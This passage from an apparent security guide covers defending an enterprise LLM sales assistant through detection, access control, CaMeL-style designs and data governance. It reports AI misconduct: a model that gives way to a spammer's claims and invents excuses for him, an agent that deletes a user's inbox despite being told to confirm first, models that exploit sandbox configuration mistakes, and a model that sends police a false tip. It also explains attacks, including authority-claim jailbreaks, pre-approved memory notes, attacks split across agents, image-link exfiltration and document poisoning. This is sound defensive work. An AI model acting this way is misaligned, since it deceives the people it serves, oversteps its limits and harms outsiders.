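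Anthropic instead rates the jailbreaks themselves. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports a five-level scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. This approach probably suits a model provider better than a company running one application. The provider has to judge a technique that thousands of people could copy before it knows what any of them will do with it, whereas the company can usually find out what happened.

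### What an alert should record

Investigators need records to tell whether an alert reflects a real attack. In its playbook, Microsoft tells them to establish first who used the system and when, then what the system opened, and only then to interpret the detector's warning. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a positive jailbreak flag in the Copilot logs as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack.

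For the sales assistant, a usable alert would contain at least:

- the user's identity, the network address and the name of the application
- the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the text it scored, whether that was a prompt, a document or a reply
- every document and record that the application retrieved, with its source and how sensitive it is
- every tool call, including its arguments, its result and any refusal by an access rule
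- what the system did in response to the flag

According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include the user, the time, the agent, the files opened and their sensitivity labels. Each prompt has a jailbreak flag and each document has a separate injection flag, which helps investigators tell an abusive employee from one who opened a hostile file. The audit log leaves out the full text of prompts and replies, so investigators have to get that from another system. How long to keep that text is a data governance decision.

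Applications that a company builds itself need more care, because their requests to the model service often identify only the application and not the person using it. Microsoft lets developers attach the user's identity and network address to each call to its Azure OpenAI service, so staff can block that user or link alerts. The fields are optional, and a call still succeeds if a developer misspells a field's name. The company might discover the mistake only during an incident, so it should trigger a test alert and check that the user's identity appears.

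With these details, an investigator could establish fairly quickly that a flagged PDF led the assistant to open one customer's record, that the mail tool rejected an unknown address, and that two colleagues had opened the same file. Microsoft advises containing an incident before investigating it fully. Within the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs and restricts access. Over the next day it extends the blocks to variants of the attack, and in the following weeks it fixes the underlying weakness. The team has to keep monitoring after each step, because an attack that fails once may succeed against the same model the next day.

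### When the attacker simply lies

Much research on jailbreaks concerns elaborate text, such as role-play templates, coded messages and strings of near-gibberish. Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, found something plainer in August 2026 when it studied prompt logs from attackers' own machines. Nick Biasini, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had been using AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and had exposed the logs online by mistake.

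Talos found that the attacker usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers said they owned the target. Others called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some split a job across several sessions and files. One fraudster saved a note in the tool's memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so each new session began with that claim in place.

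In one case, a man running a bulk email operation asked whether his plan was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that his website used to have about 50 million users, the model reversed its view and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. In another case, short claims such as "it's my own site" preceded active attacks on login systems. That operator's tool tried about 1.9 million passwords on one target, without success.

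The study cannot show how often such claims work. Talos gives no total for the logs, attackers or requests it examined, though it gives the size of some cases, such as 64 sessions for one operator and five for another. The sample consists of people careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful attackers may behave differently. For one operation that stole passwords and keys, Talos recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation. It also could not always tell criminals from legitimate security testers. The models sometimes refused requests. One would not test a company's systems without written authorisation, and a different attacker met so much resistance that he switched to an uncensored model. Talos treats guardrails as a whole, so its findings do not separate a model's own refusals from the effects of detectors around it.

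Even so, a detector trained mainly on exotic attacks is likely to miss a claim like the one in the logs, "This is my server." A perplexity filter will pass it because it is ordinary English, and it bears little resemblance to the jailbreak templates used to train a classifier. Training the detector to flag the claim itself brings back the base-rate problem. If 1,000 people a day say they own the system they are asking about and ten are lying, only 1% of the alerts will be real. Biasini made a similar point to Axios, saying that the models have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

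A detector is more likely to work if it scores what the exchange produces, such as a working password-guessing tool aimed at a live website, as well as how the user asked for it. This can still fail if the attacker splits the work into small enough pieces. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that spread an attack over more than a dozen agents, none of which held the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused. Monitoring is unlikely to detect such an attack unless it connects sessions by account and by target.

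The other remedy is to check the claim outside the prompt. OpenAI asks people who want to use its models for high-risk security work to verify their identity. The company with the sales assistant has an easier task, because it already knows who its managers are. If a representative types that a manager has approved access to a colleague's commission, the application can look for the approval in the company's records and ignore the typed claim.

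## Access control: limiting what a deceived model can do

Access control is designed on the assumption that somebody will eventually deceive the model, and it is meant to keep the damage small. One example is checking a claim of approval against company records.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The textbook example is a compiler on a shared computer that has permission to write to the system's billing file, although its users do not. If a user tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrites the bills, because it relies on its own permission and never checks the user's. Engineers can fix this completely by making the compiler use the user's permission for any file the user names.

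SQL injection has an equally complete fix, the parameterised query. Suppose a website looks up customers with a command ending in `name = '...'` and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out the command's structure first, then treats the visitor's text only as a value to compare with stored names.

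An LLM has no such first step, because it takes in commands and data together. Training only makes it less likely to follow instructions in a PDF. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites results from an online arena in which attackers made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

David C therefore advises engineers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to restrict those tools with safeguards that do not depend on an LLM. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

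He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer may see their own orders but not another customer's, and may not send email from the company's account. Once the sales assistant has read the customer's PDF, it should be able to do no more than that customer could.

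Taken literally, the rule forbids even a routine request to summarise a PDF, look up the customer's discount and send a reply. The assistant could look up the discount before opening the PDF, but it has to send the reply afterwards. The reply therefore needs authorisation from something the PDF has not influenced, such as a fixed rule, a plan made in advance or a person.

### Permissions for the sales assistant

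The easiest way to connect the assistant to the customer database is through a service account, which belongs to the application rather than to any one person. That account needs access to every record any user might want. If the company has 40,000 customers and each representative handles 200, an injected instruction could reach all 40,000 through the service account but only 200 through the representative's own permissions. The application should pass the representative's identity to the database, so that the database applies the same rules as if she had opened it herself. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks, recommends this approach, along with read-only tools and a checkpoint between the model and the systems it calls.

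Two hundred records is still far more than one request needs. The application could give the assistant a credential that only allows it to read one customer's record and expires after five minutes. An instruction to open a different record would then fail, and a thief would have little time to use a stolen credential. The application has to set these limits before the model reads the PDF, or the PDF could influence them. The five-minute expiry does not protect against an injected instruction that takes effect at once.

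OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For example, the sales assistant's credential for the mail tool shows that it may send email, but not that it may send a particular customer's price list to a particular address.

Tool allowlists and typed parameters restrict individual actions. An allowlist names the tools the assistant may call, and the software refuses all others. The assistant has no reason to delete records or run code, so the company leaves those tools off the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions a stricter version in which the model commits to a set of tools for each task and the software disables the rest.

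Typed parameters restrict what can go into each call. A mail tool that accepts any address could let an attacker direct mail to anyone. If the tool accepts only a customer number and looks up the address itself, the model has no field for an outsider's address. Similarly, a discount field might accept only a number from 0 to 15. The body of the email is harder to restrict because the assistant has to write it.

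Data can also leave without the mail tool. An injected instruction might make the model write an image link with a customer's details in the web address. When the representative's browser loads the image, it sends the whole address to the attacker's server. The company can prevent this by letting the assistant and its chat window connect only to listed sites. For an agent that has to search the web, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a looser limit that allows addresses returned by trusted sources but not addresses the agent constructed itself.

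If the assistant needs to run code, perhaps to analyse a spreadsheet, the code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the company's files or network. A sandbox protects only as well as it is configured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests. The review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's sandbox tooling, but it did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes. None of those mistakes led to a compromise of outside systems.

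### Asking a person first

When a legitimate action is hard to undo, the software can hold it until somebody approves it. The software has to enforce the hold because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

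Large platforms require human approval only for certain actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a reviewer. This limit is meant to prevent approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them without looking.

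Yan tested how well approval works with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group saw only the requests a model had picked out, which included all seven extra actions. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

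| Who decides | People | Requests per person | Extra actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model chooses what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60.4% |

The standing rules did worst because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules permitted only 15 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group.

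The 40.3% overstates the problem a little. One of the seven actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which few would call harmful and 30 of the 34 people approved. Without it, the rate is 32%. The participants also had no money or data of their own at stake, and no attacker had designed the requests to look innocent. Even so, people who reviewed only 18 actions approved about a third of those nobody had asked for. The software would have blocked all of those unrequested actions if the assistant had lacked the permissions.

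In everyday use, many people stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A useful request from the sales assistant would read "Send Acme's price list to an address not on Acme's account" and show the address.

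Sending reviewers more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and found that the safest policy sent them fewer than the maximum. This was a simulation rather than a study of people, but it agrees with the complaints about fatigue. The company might let the sales assistant reply to a customer's known address without review, require review for new addresses and block bulk exports.

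*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating reviewers between tasks, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the result. A representative on commission is therefore a poor choice to approve an unusual discount for her own customer.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and uses that to decide what an agent may do with it. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier design, which uses two LLMs. A privileged LLM plans the work from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. A quarantined LLM processes the untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in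 his design. If the plan says to send a document to the address in some notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address.

Suppose a representative asks the sales assistant to summarise the order that Acme sent and email the summary to the contact named in the order. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The privileged LLM reads the request, but not the PDF, and writes a short program:

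```
order = read_file("acme_order.pdf")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise this order", order)
contact = quarantined_llm("Find the contact's email address", order)
send_email(to=contact, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, opens the PDF. It attaches tags to the contents that record where they came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
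3. The quarantined LLM produces the summary and the address. The interpreter can require the second answer to have the form of an email address. Both results inherit the PDF's tags because they derive from it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy that the company has written: the recipient must be someone it trusts. The address came from an untrusted PDF, so unless it is already on the company's list, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the representative.

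A hidden line in the PDF instructing the assistant to forward all customer records would fail, because the program has no step that opens those records and the LLM that could add one never receives the PDF. If the hidden line replaced the contact's address, the policy in step 4 would catch the change. But if the hidden line made the quarantined LLM write a false summary, the program would still email that summary to the intended recipient.

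The division also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined LLM has the easier task, so a company could run a small one on its own machines, and the provider of the privileged LLM would never see the PDF.

CaMeL's tracking has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that it tags a variable when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. An attacker can therefore learn something from an unchanged value, such as whether an account balance is above some amount. The tracking also doesn't cover the loop that retries failed programs, through which a program could leak a secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's policies make it hard to express a rule about the order of events, such as "send no quote until a manager has signed it off", because they are what *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls "temporally local".

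### What CaMeL costs

An agent under CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, which can read each tool's result before choosing its next step. CaMeL's privileged LLM has to write the program without seeing the results, so it needs an exact description of the format that each tool returns, and it can't change the plan if a document contains something unexpected.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in task success on 112 multi-step professional tasks. A coordinating agent passed the work to four specialised agents, and each agent ran CaMeL without any policies. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

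To test security, they used a version of AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

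On these figures, a company using GPT-5.5 would lose some function and gain nothing. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every frontier model tried. CaMeL's main value for a strong model is protection against attacks outside the benchmark.

The few attacks that still worked against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but then pasted it into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels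 for instructions and data, which stopped every attack but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. A sales assistant that hands its email to a separate mail agent would need the same fix.

None of these tests switched on CaMeL's policies. Garby and colleagues did so on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori:

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
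|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, policies on | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks, but they also stopped nearly half of the work CaMeL could do without them. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margins of error exceed 20 points either way. A similar system lost about as much on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, completing 15 of 21 with its policies off and 8 with them on.

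Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task alone would never include, so it failed even without a policy. Policies matter in the remaining cases, such as when the user wants to send money and the attacker wants to change the recipient.

Randori recovers the lost tasks by letting the planning LLM mark exceptions before it sees any untrusted data. For example, it can mark the payment details in a particular bill as acceptable. Both successful attacks exploited such an exception. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tags could not prevent this because the task required the agent to follow whatever instructions the file contained.

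The loss may be greater in real work, where tasks change as they go along. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on such tasks. On AgentDojo, most of them had left GPT-4o's task success rate under attack above 50%, about the same as with no defence. On the changing tasks, every defence that used GPT-4o sharply reduced that rate.

### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All of them follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The comparison sets out six patterns, which the sales assistant could use like this:

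| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Turns a request into one of a few fixed actions, such as "show the last order", and never reads the result | Choose any action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | Lists its tool calls before it opens the PDF and cannot add others | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
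| Map-reduce | Gives each PDF to a separate LLM without tools, which answers only "order" or "not an order" | Make one PDF count as an order |
| Dual LLM | Has one LLM plan and another read, and handles the results without looking at them | Change the results, including an address |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program before it opens the PDF, as CaMeL does | Change the body of an email |
| Context minimisation | Turns the user's request into a database query, then deletes the request before it writes a reply | Influence the query |

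The patterns deliberately make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current LLMs can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can. This suits the sales assistant fairly well, because most of a representative's requests involve the same few steps, which a fixed plan would cover. A customer-facing chatbot could manage with the action selector alone. The patterns are least suited to open-ended work, such as investigating why a large customer has stopped ordering, because the assistant can't know which records it will need until it has read some of them.

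Context minimisation is the design pattern aimed at a hostile user. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the chatbot first turns the message into a search for current offers. It then writes a quote without the message in its prompt, so the demand can't affect the wording.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule is easier to apply because it needs no new architecture. It lists three properties that an agent can have:

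- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until someone can detect prompt injection reliably, an agent should have at most two of these three in a session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent and approve its actions.

The sales assistant has all three, since it reads customers' PDFs, opens customer records and sends email. Removing A would mean accepting documents only from trusted senders, which is impractical for a company that wants new customers. Without B, the assistant couldn't look up a discount. The best option is to restrict C, so that the assistant can send email only to addresses already on the customer's account, or only after the representative has checked the draft. An agent can also change which of the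 three it has during a task, for example by reading the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal records.

The rule targets the most serious result of prompt injection, in which an attacker steals data or takes control of a system. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, spam or false statements in a reply. It can also fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it, and Yan's results suggest this will happen fairly often.

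### What permissions cannot stop

Access control cannot stop an attack that requires no forbidden action. If a user persuades the assistant to write malware or abusive text in the chat window, the assistant calls no tools and accesses no records, so no access rule applies. Only the model's training or a detector can prevent this kind of attack.

A user can also misuse access the company deliberately gave. A representative who is leaving for a competitor may ask the assistant to list all 200 of her customers with their discounts. The request will pass every permission check, because she needs those records for her job. A cap on the number of records she can open per hour would slow her down, and session monitoring might flag the request as unusual.

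Wrong answers also pass the checks, and an attacker can cause them on purpose. For example, text hidden in a PDF can turn an order for 100 units into one for 1,000.

The rules also need constant maintenance. Staff change roles, customers change addresses and developers add tools, and each change can make a policy too loose or too strict. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system in Amazon's cloud. Using an LLM to maintain the rules saves work but makes the access controls less reliable. Yan had an LLM sort tools by what they do, so that rules such as "never delete" could apply to all of them. It missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have.

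Permissions also limit harm when nobody is attacking. In October 2026, Anthropic reported several unintended actions that its models had taken during tests and internal use. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. When it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police an invented tip.

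The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Rule of Two would probably not have helped either, because an agent that reads random web pages and fills in forms but has no private data has only two of the three properties. A rule in the browser software that blocked all form submissions would have stopped the tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

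## Data governance: limiting what a model can reveal or be fed

Permissions limit what the sales assistant can do with the company's data. Data governance comes earlier and determines which data the assistant can reach and which documents outsiders can give it.

An LLM gets its facts from the parameters it learned in training and from its current prompt, which includes any retrieved documents, tool results and saved memories. A jailbreak can't extract a file that was in neither the training data nor the prompt, although the model might still guess or work out some of its contents.

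| Route | What it might carry in the sales assistant | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Old customer emails, included to teach the company's style | Choose the training documents and restrict who may use the model |
| Prompt | A password in the system prompt, or a whole customer record | Keep secrets out and send fewer fields |
| Retrieval | A price list, or a file in a folder that too many people can open | Check the user's rights on each document |
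| Memory | A note from last month's conversation | Limit what can write notes and how long they last |

Data governance mistakes are hardest to correct when the data has entered a model through training. Most companies rent a model that somebody else trained, but some fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own documents. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, that fine-tuning removes the access restrictions between departments. Anyone who can use the model may obtain facts from any of its training documents, sometimes in paraphrase, which a search for copied text would miss.

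Their rule lets a person use the fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara may all read the price guide, Ana and Ben may read the contract templates, and only Ana may read the pay policy. A model for all three people can train on one document, a model for Ana and Ben on two, and a model for Ana alone on three. One way to choose is to multiply the number of people by the number of documents and pick the highest result. This gives 3, 4 and 3, so the company would build the model for Ana and Ben. Finding the best combination is very slow with thousands of files, so Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a shortcut that starts from the existing access lists.

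### Finding every AI system in use

A company can't govern data that goes to a system it doesn't know about. An inventory lists each AI use with its owner, its provider, the data that goes in and the tools it can call. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* recommends naming an owner or supplier for each component, because one product may combine a rented model with a classifier the company runs itself.

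Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, is the hard part of data governance. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report from Netskope, a security vendor, that almost a third of workers use AI covertly at work. A sales representative who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account avoids every control the company has built, including its logs. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists shadow AI among 21 data risks.

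Blocking chatbot sites works on the company's computers but not on the representative's own phone. The OWASP AI Exchange considers the best remedy to be a good approved alternative and a clear explanation of the risks. Network records and expense claims can reveal some of the tools in use, and a survey may reveal others if employees are told they won't be punished for their answers.

### Classification and labels

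Classification means sorting documents by how much harm their release would do, and a label on each file records the result. Microsoft gives the example of a company that has five labels, from "Public" to "Highly Confidential", and wants to keep its most sensitive files away from Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. An administrator writes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that lists the labels to exclude, and Copilot then leaves the contents of files and emails with those labels out of its answers.

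A label blocks nothing unless some rule refers to it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check for such a rule before they assure the legal department that Copilot can't read a "Highly Confidential" library. Even then, Microsoft lists several gaps:

- The check doesn't scan files that a user uploads into a prompt, only the text that the user types.
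- The rule doesn't cover calendar invites or emails sent before 1 January 2025.
- An excluded file can still appear among an answer's citations. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a comedy sketch about a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", a title that gives away a good deal by itself.
- A change to the rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.

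The data loss prevention (DLP) rule that blocks Copilot from processing sensitivity-labeled files used to cover only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company keeps them, and Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June 2026 as the expected completion date.

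New files need labels too. According to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label among their sources since July 2026. A report based on one highly confidential file and nine public ones is therefore labelled highly confidential. This may restrict access to some harmless reports, but it ensures that a summary keeps the protection of the original.

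### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even when a company's DLP rule excluded them. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's 3 February service advisory, which gave the cause as a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The fault doesn't appear to have affected other folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

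A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already allowed to see. The spokesperson also said that data protection policies had "remained intact". The policy settings may have been intact, but the software did not apply them in two folders.

The failure still mattered because confidential text in a prompt can end up in a summary that the user forwards without noticing. The same prompt can also contain an injected instruction to send that text out. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot, had already shown that the product was a target.

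A DLP rule is a deterministic control, but a programming error can make it give the same wrong result every time. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so that folder is easy to test. After the fix arrived, it sent a labelled email about an invented project and then asked Copilot about the project. A company can repeat this test for each folder and file type, and again after updates.

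### Sending the model less

Minimisation means giving the model only the data the task needs. If a customer record has 60 fields and the representative asks for the current discount, the tool could return only the customer number, the discount and its expiry date. An injected instruction then can't obtain the customer's bank details from that result, even if nobody labelled them.

Applications often send the model more data than a task needs because they are easier to build that way. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), a summary of OWASP's guide, warns about systems that put entire documents and full conversation histories into the prompt. Sending less requires somebody to decide which fields each task needs, and an assistant with too little context gives worse answers.

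### Checking rights before a document enters the prompt

An application usually makes documents searchable by splitting them into chunks and converting each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the embeddings in a vector store. When the representative asks a question, the application converts the question into an embedding too and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

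Documents often lose their permissions when they are copied into a vector store. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, vector stores rarely enforce the access rules of the systems the documents came from. The model may then reveal the contents of a file restricted to the finance team to any user who asks about them.

Permission-aware retrieval applies the source data's access rules in the AI application. Pangea's *Permissions don’t persist in AI apps and that’s a big problem* outlines the first three steps below, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the last.

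1. The application reads each document's access list from the original system.
2. It stores that list with every chunk of the document.
3. When the representative asks a question, the application establishes who she is and searches only the chunks that she may read.
4. Just before a chunk enters the prompt, the application checks her rights again and can remove details that she may not see, such as a home address in an otherwise permitted file.

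The last check helps when rights have changed since the application copied them. Without it, a representative who moves to another region could keep access to her old customers' files for up to a day if the application updates its copies every night. If a check fails because a server is down, the application should return no documents. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that an attacker may cause such failures on purpose, hoping the system will fall back to unfiltered results.

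A company can instead build a separate store for each group. NHIMG's *RAG access control gaps expose a new identity governance problem* notes that this reduces mixing but duplicates data and takes more work to run. It describes filters on each document as more precise but harder to maintain at scale. Separate stores suit cases where there are only a few groups and they should never see each other's data, such as two client companies. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes how a shared store could return one group's business information to another. Filters make more sense inside the sales team, where access differs by customer.

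When a company deletes a record, it also has to delete the record's embeddings from the store. SecureFlag warns that a customer record can survive as an embedding after the original is gone. Someone who can read the store may be able to reconstruct the text from the embeddings, even though they look like meaningless numbers, so the store needs the same protection as the original files.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the application should check the access rights of everyone involved in the exchange. In their example, Bob emails Alice a message with hidden instructions, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves a document that Alice is allowed to read but Bob is not, then encodes its contents in an innocent-looking draft. Alice may not notice the leak even if she reviews both the email and the draft.

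Their remedy is to retrieve only documents that both people may read. When replying to a customer, the sales assistant could then use the published price list and that customer's orders, but not internal notes about the lowest acceptable price. This would prevent the leak, but it would also withhold notes that the representative may well want when she drafts an offer. She could ask about them in a separate session and write the offer herself.

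### When an ordinary question leaks a file

Permission-aware retrieval enforces existing permissions, even when they are wrong. Suppose a sales manager shared a folder called "Planning" with the whole company three years ago so that another team could read one slide deck. Last month, somebody saved a spreadsheet there listing next quarter's targets, every representative's commission and the names of two people who are about to lose their jobs.

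A representative asks the assistant, "What are my targets for next quarter?" The application finds the spreadsheet, confirms that she may read it and puts it in the prompt. The assistant gives her the targets and also tells her that a colleague's job ends in February.

No jailbreak detector should flag this exchange. The question is innocent, the spreadsheet contains no hidden instruction, and the application opened only a file she had permission to open. A detector that flagged the question would also flag everyone else who asks about their targets. A filter on the reply might look for words about redundancy, but human resources staff need to discuss redundancies.

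The spreadsheet was exposed before the company had an assistant, but someone would have had to look for it. John quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, as saying that permission systems relied on that effort to deter curious people and that agents don't get tired. Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

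The lasting fix is to correct the folder's permissions. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka of the vendor Concentric AI recommends doing this before connecting an assistant. For companies that have already connected one, Office365ITPros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot. This is a useful stopgap because a company can hide its payroll and legal sites immediately and correct the permissions on individual folders later.

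### Secrets in prompts

Some data should not be in a prompt, whoever the user is. A developer might put a password in the system prompt, or a key for an outside service in a tool description, so that the model can use it. A user who gets the model to repeat its instructions then has that password or key.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the prompt. The software that runs a tool should hold any key the tool needs and add it after the model requests the call, so the model never receives the key. That software should also hold the access rules. If the system prompt says that customers in the tier "GOLD_42A" get special treatment, an attacker who extracts the prompt knows which tier to claim.

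Tool names and parameters are a lesser risk, since the model needs some of them to work. They can still help an attacker plan a prompt injection, which is another reason to limit the tools for each task. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list ranks sensitive information disclosure second among LLM risks and hidden context exposure eighth.

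### Poisoned documents and memories

An attacker can also use the document store to feed the model false information. Suppose the application automatically files every email attachment in a store that the whole sales team searches. An attacker emails a PDF titled "Updated discount policy", saying that new customers get 30% off. Weeks later, a sales representative who has never heard of the attacker asks about discounts. The PDF closely matches her question, so the application retrieves it and the assistant repeats the false policy.

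This is poisoning, which means planting content for a model to use later. The planted text may contain only false facts, or it may contain instructions, which makes it an indirect prompt injection. A detector may catch the instructions but is unlikely to catch a plain sentence about discounts. Permission checks don't help, because everyone on the team is allowed to read the PDF. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* makes the same point about malicious instructions in documents with a low classification.

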